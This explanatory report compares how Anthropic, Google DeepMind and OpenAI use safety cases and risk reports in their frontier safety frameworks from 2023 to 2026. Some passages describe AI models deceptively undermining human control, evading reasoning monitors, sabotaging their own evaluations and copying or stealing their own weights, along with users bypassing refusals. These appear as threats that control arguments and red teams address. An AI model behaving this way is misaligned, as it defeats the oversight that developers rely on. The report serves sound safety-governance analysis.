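# Safety cases, affirmative cases and safety reports in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

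## What a safety case is and what the three frameworks do

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build large general-purpose AI models, and each publishes a policy on the most severe harms such models could cause, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI research that outruns human oversight. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. These policies are usually called frameworks. A framework sets out what the company must show before it trains a dangerous model further, uses it internally or releases it, and most versions require a written document showing this. The names of these documents have changed often and include safety case, affirmative case, capability report, safeguards report and risk report. The oldest name, safety case,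 comes from industries that had to argue that their reactors and aircraft were safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by safety and law researchers at the University of York. Aerospace firms and carmakers use them too, and the practice has since spread to health care and high-rise buildings. British regulations of 1994 also required railway operators to have them.

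A safety case starts with a claim that names the system, its use and its setting. The claim includes the word "acceptably" because some risk, which engineers call residual risk, will remain after all precautions. The argument gives the reasons why the claim should hold. Evidence supports the individual steps of the argument, and can include design calculations, failure records and maintenance logs as well as tests. Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, breaking the top claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each.

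An invented example shows how a safety case differs from a list of test results. A railway wants to open an automatic level crossing on a branch line where trains run at up to 80 km/h. Its engineers have lowered the barrier 10,000 times without a failure, run the motor at −20 °C and confirmed that the track sensor detects every train. These results are good, but nobody can tell from them whether a train will hit a lorry.

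In a safety case, the engineers would claim that the crossing is acceptably safe for road traffic on this line at this speed. They would argue that a collision requires a vehicle to be on the rails when the train arrives. The sensor is 600 metres up the line, and a train at 80 km/h takes 27 seconds to cover that distance. The barrier takes 10 seconds to come down and the slowest lorry takes another 12 seconds to clear the rails, which leaves a margin of 5 seconds. The barrier drops under its own weight if the power fails, and the train gets a red signal if the sensor fails. The barrier trials are evidence for one step of this argument, and the other steps need their own evidence.

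Now the railway raises the speed limit to 120 km/h. Every test result is still true, but the train covers the 600 metres in 18 seconds and the crossing needs 22, so the safety case has failed. The engineers can see where it failed because they wrote down the step that depended on the speed.

Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and a test flight without a crash would not show that it is safe. Manufacturers test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but these tests are one step among many. Safety engineers therefore expect a safety case to begin when a system is designed and to stay in use until the system is retired.

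Interest in safety cases for AI grew quickly from 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic. In an early definition quoted by Feakins and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ordered set of reasons why a system will probably not do serious harm where it is deployed. Researchers at the institute have since sketched possible safety cases for language models. One is an inability argument, based on the claim that the model lacks the skill to carry out a dangerous cyberattack. Another is a control argument, which relies on the restrictions and monitoring around the model and is meant to hold even if the model tries to cause harm. The two need quite different evidence, and the same division appears in the AI companies' documents.

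### How a framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and later compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most centre on a conditional promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before continuing.

The company therefore begins by describing the ability in advance, in what is called a capability threshold. The three companies set similar thresholds for biological weapons in the versions that METR compared. Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerned meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats,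 compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), looked at whether the model gave actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". None of these definitions includes a numerical cutoff, so a test score alone cannot settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and somebody has to judge whether the help is "significant" or "meaningful".

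The companies then run tests, which they call evaluations. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted, on the web page where it logs changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that the risk it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

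If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to put protections in place. Some guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without restrictions. Others apply to the product, such as filters on questions and answers, checks on who gets access, and monitoring for misuse. Anthropic grouped both kinds into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), of which ASL-3 matters most in its 2025 documents.

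The companies also set when the protections must be ready. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches "High". For the higher threshold, "Critical", it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. A company that cannot meet the requirement in time is supposed to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Both groups include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It rewrote that commitment in February 2026.

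What remains is to write down the findings and take a decision on them.

### The documents and the decision

A company needs one document to assess whether a model is dangerous and another to assess whether its protections are good enough. Anthropic introduced a separate report for each purpose in October 2024, and OpenAI did so in April 2025.

In a Capability Report (OpenAI writes "Capabilities Report"), the company states whether a model has reached a threshold. If the report shows convincingly that it has not, no further protections are required. In a Safeguards Report, the company takes the danger as given and describes which protections are in place and how well they work. If a model answers most questions on an expert virology test, that result belongs in a Capability Report. It does not help anyone judge whether someone with an ordinary account could get the same answers past the filters.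 To find that out, the company has to pay people to attack the filters and report how far they got. Further training or better prompting can overturn a finding that a model lacks an ability, and a finding that the filters hold lasts only until somebody discovers a way around them.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has covered abilities and protections together in a periodic Risk Report, which also gives its view of the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists eight numbered claims under the heading "core argument" for the threat from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

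The people who review a document are often not the people who decide, and the frameworks differ in how much power they give to each. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the reports and makes a recommendation about release, and the company's leadership decides. SAG has final authority over some other matters, such as approving the threat models in version 2, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm.

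Anthropic's procedure has more stages. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company specialists draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who approve the report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They must receive the criticism but do not have to follow it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust with a role in the company's governance, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

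The one exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same risk, which it calls marginal risk analysis. The board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report themselves. Anthropic must also engage outside reviewers in some circumstances, but they only publish comments and recommendations and have no vote. A sentence such as "experts reviewed the report" can therefore describe anything from advice that management was free to ignore to approval that it needed.

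### From voluntary policy to law

The frameworks began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Anthropic (2026) still called the RSP a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires every large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that explains how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act is voluntary, but it commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk for their models.

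Anthropic keeps its legal duties separate from the RSP. It explains in version 3.4 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses the statutory definition in Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance documents. Its legal obligations may therefore differ from its RSP commitments. Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to go further. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements, the first of which was a requirement to assess risks. He described the steps Anthropic had already taken in that direction as voluntary.

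A company can also revise a voluntary policy when it likes, subject to its own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day the text takes effect.

### The versions

Nine versions of Anthropic's framework took effect between September 2023 and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its own, from May 2024 to April 2026. OpenAI published a beta version in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. METR still listed version 2 as current in December 2025.

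| Date | Framework | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | Beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.1 |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework | 2 |
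| 14 May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 |

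The version numbers roughly indicate how much changed. Anthropic describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, while 2.2 amended only a footnote about which insiders the company's security must be able to withstand. But some small revisions shifted power, such as version 3.2, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

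## 2023: the first Anthropic and OpenAI policies relied on tests and scorecards

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its protections could handle. The policy addressed catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Test results determined whether Anthropic had to stop. It did not have to write an argument that a model was safe before training or releasing it. OpenAI followed in December with a policy built around a scorecard.

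### The tests in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. This level was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

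Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the second of these. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads a language model across poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic had no numerical threshold for biological weapons and was still working out the tests with outside experts.

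Testing takes time, and a model can improve while it is being tested. Anthropic therefore aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the "effective compute" at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. A model that just misses the trigger could grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test, which should still leave it below the dangerous level. If the true gap is only threefold, however, the model could become dangerous before it is tested again.

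If a test triggered before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, it had to design new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic had to lock down the weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of information security would help decide whether to delete them.

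Before an ASL-3 model's release, world-class experts also had to test its protections by spending at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from it. The model could be released only if they failed.

Anthropic's policy required some documentation, but did not require the company to combine it into a safety case for a particular model. Before each training run, Anthropic had to make an internal, non-binding forecast of the model's abilities. Before training an ASL-3 model, it had to define ASL-4 and the tests for it. It had to publish a model card for each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, evaluations and intended uses, and to publish evaluation results after deployment where possible. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter on how well the company was carrying out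 the policy, including any deficiencies.

### "Affirmative case" in 2023

Version 1.0 does not contain the phrase "safety case", and it uses the word "affirmative" twice. The first use is in a passage on why the higher levels might be hard to meet, where Anthropic wrote that meeting them might require research breakthroughs to give "affirmative evidence of a model's safety (which is generally not possible today)".

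The second use is in a section of early thoughts on ASL-4. Anthropic guessed that it would need enough progress in alignment training, evaluation and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to make an "affirmative case" that its models "will not autonomously attempt to strategically undermine our safety measures" or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Anthropic expected these ideas to change and did not commit to them at the time. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compares the policy with British government guidance, also lists the affirmative case among Anthropic's "tentative" measures.

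Anthropic raised the idea at ASL-4 because it thought a model at that level might be able to undermine its own evaluation. A clean test result would then be weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model could produce it on purpose. A milder form of this problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. For the lower levels, it relied on thorough testing and the buffer.

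Anthropic's public announcement sounded more ambitious than the policy itself. Anthropic compared the policy with the testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before a product reaches the market, and said higher levels would require "increasingly strict demonstrations of safety". At ASL-3, the demonstration required for release was mainly that experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model.

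Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published in May, began to shift the burden of proof. It committed the company to showing that dangerous abilities were absent, or else acting as if they were present, so an inconclusive test would count against the model. The Capability and Safeguards Reports followed in October, in a process that Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

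The first version was stricter than its successors about the baseline for measuring a model's risk. A footnote ruled out baselines that included other companies' language models, because Anthropic feared a race to the bottom. Version 3.4, by contrast, allows marginal risk analysis.

### Who approved at Anthropic

Anthropic's board of directors approved version 1.0 of the policy and had to approve any changes to it. Anthropic had to share evaluation results promptly with the board and the trust, but the policy did not name anyone who had to sign off on a model's evaluation or release. The board had an indirect say in whether training resumed after a false alarm, because the policy had to be changed first.

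The policies mostly left outside checks for later. Anthropic mentioned external audits in its ASL-4 sketch, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outsiders to examine both the methods and the individual results at ASL-3 or sooner. They also thought the thresholds were too vague and probably too high. They noted that the maximum annual probability other industries tolerate for an accident killing 1,000 people or more ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion, and suggested that AI companies adopt similar limits. This would be hard, since even their own comparison relies on estimates of rare catastrophes that differ from study to study.

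### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, has a simpler design. The company planned to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. For weapons, "low" meant that the model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and "medium" meant that it gave meaningful help to people who were already experts. The company would use the upper two levels to decide whether work could continue.

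| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all kinds of software, or plans and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create one | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the production cycle without human help |
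| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research entirely alone |

Each category received a pre-mitigation score and a post-mitigation score. For the first, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested versions of the model without protections, including some specially trained for the misuse in question. For the second, it ran the same tests with protections in place. The team had to test as often as needed to catch a real change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

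A model whose first score reached "high", without protections, needed hardened security. Under the second score, OpenAI could release a model only if every category scored "medium" or below after mitigation. It could develop a model further only if every category scored "high" or below, with an exception for work that made the model safer. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) still described both limits as current.

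OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model that scored "high" after mitigation. It defined deployment as release for external impact, so its limit on deployment did not cover use by its own staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment measures also applied to internal use.

### A model that goes from high to medium

OpenAI illustrated the scheme with a newly trained model that scores "high" for persuasion. One of its proposed tests compared how much political articles by the model and by people changed readers' beliefs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an ordinary newspaper opinion piece changes the minds of 5 readers in 100, and an article by the model without safeguards changes the minds of 20. The team judges the model to be as persuasive as a national campaigner, so its first score is "high".

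OpenAI must now tighten security and cannot release the model in its current form. It trains the model to refuse requests for political persuasion and adds monitoring. When the team repeats the test, the articles change the minds of 6 readers in 100, about as many as the opinion piece does. The second score is "medium", and OpenAI may release the model if the other categories also score "medium" or lower.

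The 6 is the weak point, because the model still has its unprotected ability and a user who finds a way round the refusals gets the 20 back. OpenAI told its testers to look for the worst known case in the second round too, but the score still depended on how hard they tried. The test would also miss some protections. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted users could lower its score to "medium", but such a model gives the same answers as before. In April 2025, OpenAI turned the scorecard into a Capabilities Report and moved the protections into a separate report, as described in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

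The beta also left open how the team should turn results into levels. Its sample scorecard had "X%" and "Y%" where the figures would go. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was glad the policy existed but found it very vague, and thought it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

Neither "safety case" nor "affirmative" occurs in the beta. OpenAI came closest to demanding a positive argument for models that reach "critical" before mitigation, where it said it needed "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. It did not explain what evidence would be dependable enough. Like Anthropic's affirmative case, this demand applied only to the most dangerous models and concerned what a model might do of its own accord. However, OpenAI included the demand among its safety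 baselines, whereas Anthropic had presented its affirmative case as a guess about the future.

### From the Preparedness team to the board

In the same persuasion example, OpenAI's Preparedness team enters the "high" score in its monthly report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. The report includes a "case" with the evidence for the new score. The case is an argument that the risk has gone up, not that the model is acceptably safe.

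SAG then weighs the evidence. Its chair, who has the final word within the group, accepts the score, and the Preparedness team works out protections with other teams. Once SAG agrees with the plan, the chair sends it to the leadership (the chief executive or someone they name). The leadership approves it, and the board sees the documents and does not object. The team keeps testing until the end of development, and an outside audit confirms the "medium" score before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

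OpenAI added a fast track for emergencies. In its second example, the team discovers a better way to prompt OpenAI's models and predicts that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk for cyberattacks within six months. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the report urgently, and training stops until protections can keep the risk score at "high".

SAG had little power of its own. The leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without SAG. OpenAI specified that the group could not "filibuster". The board could reverse the leadership's decisions and was the only body in this process that could overrule the chief executive, but OpenAI did not need the board's approval before a release. Separately, OpenAI had told the UK AI Safety Summit that a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft approved either company's deployment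 of models above a certain capability level.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy after about a year. On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect, it published a short review listing four instances where it had not met the letter of version 1.0.

Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra time made them better. It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. Some evaluations lacked elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best. In one unnamed domain, Anthropic did not design its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

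Anthropic concluded that all these instances "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". That is easy to believe about the three days, but the buffer matters more because it was the reason training could safely continue between tests. Missing elicitation techniques make the problem worse, since a model that looks weaker than it is has already used up part of the buffer. Anthropic argued that abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, and accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. It had recorded the elicitation gaps in an internal report, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

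Some of the criticism had come from a team inside Anthropic that was set up to stress-test its safety work. The team had written that the evaluations of Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, might not have drawn out the model's full capabilities, and Anthropic had shared those notes with its board.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its own compliance better. In version 2.0, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

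## Google DeepMind from May 2024 to 2026: the safety case becomes a condition of release

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used the phrase "safety case" in its 2023 policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) uses it in one row of a table. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made an approved safety case a condition for the general release of models with certain dangerous abilities. It extended the condition to some internal uses in September 2025. In April 2026, it kept the requirement but made the safety case a supplement to a broader document, the residual risk assessment.

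### Version 1.0: a safety case at one level of protection

Version 1.0 set seven capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reached one of the biosecurity levels, for example, if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

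The company also drew up four levels of protection for models in use. Level 0 consisted of the usual safety training and filters. Level 1 added safeguards against the particular dangerous ability, along with periodic tests by a red team, a group that tries to get past the safeguards. Google DeepMind named level 2 "Safety case with red team validation". Level 3 was meant to prevent anyone from accessing the dangerous ability, and the company called how to achieve this technically an open research problem.

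At level 2, Google DeepMind would use its safety case to decide how strong the safeguards had to be, given the ability and the setting, whereas the railway engineers used theirs to show that the level crossing was safe enough. For example, if the company concluded in its safety case that two incidents of serious misuse a year would be tolerable, it would set its target accordingly, and it could deploy the model only after a red team had confirmed that the safeguards met it. No later version of the framework comes as close to a numerical limit on harm, although Google DeepMind did not publish a figure in this one either.

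It was also unclear which models would need a safety case. Google DeepMind called the deployment levels illustrative and postponed matching them to the CCLs. A model could therefore reach a CCL and receive only level 1 protection, with no safety case. The framework did not name anyone who would review a safety case. If protections were not ready in time, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. It planned to implement the framework by early 2025, and had written a new version by then.

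### Version 2.0: approval before general release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, dated 4 February 2025, replaced the four deployment levels with a single procedure for every model that reached a misuse CCL, an ability that people could use to cause severe harm. These CCLs covered cyberattacks, ML R&D, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

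Under this procedure, Google DeepMind develops the safeguards and the safety case together. It might train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters, then test how well these safeguards work and study how an attacker would try to get past them. It writes up this assessment as a safety case, taking into account how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. If the argument has a gap, the team improves the safeguards and tests again.

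The "appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the safety case, and Google DeepMind can make the model generally available only after this body finds the case adequate for each CCL the model has reached. After release, the company updates the safety case through more red-teaming and changes to its threat models, and may also update the safeguards.

When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as an "assessable argument" showing how the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs "have been minimised to an acceptable level". "Assessable" means that somebody other than the writer should be able to judge whether the argument works. However, the procedure did not prescribe a structure for the argument or a minimum amount of evidence, and the company did not say what level of risk was acceptable.

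The condition applied only to general availability, which left room for smaller releases without an approved safety case. Google DeepMind also softened its language on pausing. In version 1.0 it wrote that it "would" put work on hold or take other steps if protections were not ready, but in version 2.0 it wrote that its response plan "may involve" a pause.

Google DeepMind also proposed safety cases for deceptive alignment, by which it meant AI systems purposefully undermining human control. A developer could make an inability argument, that its model does not reason well enough about its own situation to undermine control substantially. Once that was no longer true, the developer could make a control argument, that an automated monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, would catch any attempt. It would support this with a control evaluation, in which a red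 team tests the monitor. If both arguments failed, the model had reached a higher CCL, for which Google DeepMind was still looking for an answer. These proposals were advice on what AI developers should do in future, and the approval procedure covered only misuse.

### Version 3.0: internal use of models that speed up AI research

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published on 22 September 2025, requires an approved safety case for every external deployment of a model at a misuse CCL, so even a release limited to selected customers needs one.

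The company also extended the requirement to "large scale internal deployments" of models that reach a CCL for ML R&D. A model reaches the lower of the two such levels if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A model that does AI research can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas the danger from weapons-related abilities comes mainly from outsiders who get access to the model. Google DeepMind warned that AI research abilities might help a model undermine human control and might tempt companies into wider and riskier deployments.

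The safety case for such a model therefore has to cover misalignment as well as misuse. For instance, the company may present tests suggesting that neither outside attackers nor the model itself could bypass the safeguards. The company does not need a safety case to continue developing the model.

Under version 3.0, a model may reach the lower ML R&D level too late for its safety case, which is supposed to come before large-scale internal use. In version 2.0, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, but version 3.0 has only "has been used". A model now meets the definition only once it has already sped up AI progress, which presumably takes a lot of internal use. It may reach an alert threshold earlier, since Google DeepMind sets these below each CCL as a warning, but that leads to a response plan, which need not include a safety case. The company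 also removed its example of a substantial acceleration, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, so it is now harder to tell when a model has reached the level.

Google DeepMind weakened the part of its framework that deals specifically with misalignment. It dropped the two proposed safety cases for deceptive alignment, described its approach as "illustrative only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

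Google DeepMind moved its definition of a safety case from its blog into a footnote of the framework. The definition now required risks to be reduced to an "appropriate" level rather than an acceptable one. Elsewhere in the document, the company described this as a level "proportionate to the risk". It returned to "acceptable" in the next version.

### Version 3.1: a safety case on top of a risk assessment

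Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, added a lower threshold called a Tracked Capability Level (TCL). TCLs are for abilities that could lead to "significant" harm, but not the "severe" harm that CCLs cover. There are two TCLs so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind also added a note about the TCLs to the blog post that had announced version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

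A model at either kind of threshold needs a residual risk assessment, in which the company judges how much risk remains once the planned protections are in place. Only a model at a CCL also needs a safety case.

Google DeepMind also changed the role of the safety case in the decision. Under version 3.0, the assessment of the safeguards took the form of a safety case, and the reviewers had to decide whether it was adequate. Under version 3.1, they decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, and the safety case "supplements" the assessment they work from. A reviewer who finds the argument weak but believes the model is harmless would have had to reject the safety case under version 3.0, but could perhaps accept the risk on other grounds under version 3.1. The text can also be read as requiring her to approve both the safety case and the residual risk, so the change may make no difference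 in practice.

The glossary defines a safety case in nearly the same words as before, as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs to an acceptable level. For misuse, Google DeepMind says the argument may draw on factors such as how well the protections work, how widely the company will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often and how seriously people have misused such models before. For ML R&D and misalignment, it may draw on factors such as the strength of the protections relative to the model's abilities, the model's tendencies and the severity of related events.

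None of these is compulsory. The residual risk assessment draws on almost the same list, so it is hard to say what a safety case must contain that the assessment does not. The one clear difference is that a safety case has to be an argument that somebody can assess. Google DeepMind also admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that protections should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

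### What rival models already offer

The comparison with other public models is the most contentious item on the list. If a rival's model has reached the same threshold with weaker protections, Google DeepMind may count this in favour of release, on the grounds that its own model would add little to the danger. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from a second source, and strict filters on one model would mostly hinder legitimate users.

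But companies can use the argument to justify each other's releases. Suppose a rival releases a model with weak filters, and Google DeepMind cites that model to justify releasing one with slightly better filters. The rival can then cite Google DeepMind's model when it releases its next one. Each company can truthfully claim that its release added little risk, and no company has to justify the total risk.

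When Google DeepMind decides whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, it measures the model's help against a world without generative AI, not against other models. A model can therefore reach the CBRN CCL under that strict baseline, and Google DeepMind can then argue in the safety case that releasing it adds little risk because other models have reached the same level. Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic now requires extra approval for a case that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

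The company does not list rival models as a factor for ML R&D and misalignment, perhaps because another company's model is weak evidence of how its own will behave. In every area, however, it may accept a lower level of security for the weights than it recommends if the protection matches what others apply to similar models.

### Exceptions and later changes

Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model against the TCLs and CCLs before its first external deployment. It may skip this assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers, if the reviewers would find the remaining risk acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold. This exception is useful because outside testers may need access before the company knows what the model can do.

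The exception is ambiguous. Google DeepMind mentions a safety case "where a CCL has been reached", but under the exception it skips the assessment that would show whether the model has reached one. On a cautious reading, the company must assume that the model has reached the CCL and write a safety case for the small deployment, while on a looser reading it needs one only if it already knows that the model has reached the CCL.

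In version 2.0, the company promised that it "will" update the safety case, but since version 3.0 it "may" update its documents after release in response to what it learns from monitoring, including incident reports. It must send any material update to a safety case back to the reviewers, but this duty starts only once the company has decided that something needs changing. The duty does not cover the residual risk assessment of a model at a TCL.

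Google DeepMind also narrowed the conditions for reassessing a released model when it is updated. Under version 3.0 of the framework, the company carried out another risk assessment if the updated model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, it does so only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This makes the original argument more important, because the company must know what its earlier conclusion depended on to judge whether an improvement could undermine it.

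### Misalignment and internal use in version 3.1

A model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness when it can discover and use details of its setting, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. The lower deceptive alignment CCL in version 2.0 had almost the same definition, and the company suggested at the time that developers write safety cases for models that reached it. Because the threshold is now a TCL, a model that reaches it needs periodic residual risk assessments but no safety case.

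This is still more than version 3.0 required, since its misalignment thresholds had no acceptance criteria. Google DeepMind may accept the risk if protections have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second option could be hard to justify for a model that is being assessed because of its stealth. Version 3.1 no longer includes the higher threshold, which covered models that could undermine control even while someone monitors their reasoning. However, a model that reaches an ML R&D CCL needs a safety case that deals with misalignment.

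The company also changed the requirement to cover "high-risk" internal deployments instead of "large scale" ones, and gave building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D as examples. The requirement could now apply to a small team that lets a model rewrite the company's security software, but might no longer apply to widespread low-risk uses such as summarising meetings. Google DeepMind does not require approval of internal use for misuse risks, because it considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

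### A model at the CBRN TCL and another at the CBRN CCL

Two hypothetical models show what the framework requires in practice. Both help actors with low to medium resources in Google DeepMind's "reference scenarios", its descriptions of how an attack might happen. Model A creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, so it has reached the TCL. Model B, a year later, increases the expected harm at a severe scale, so it has reached the CCL.

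| Document or step | Model A (TCL) | Model B (CCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Required | Required |
| Response plan at an alert threshold | Not applicable | Required |
| Residual risk assessment | Required | Required |
| Safety case | Not required | Required |
| Security of the weights | The company judges what is adequate | Security Level 2+ recommended |
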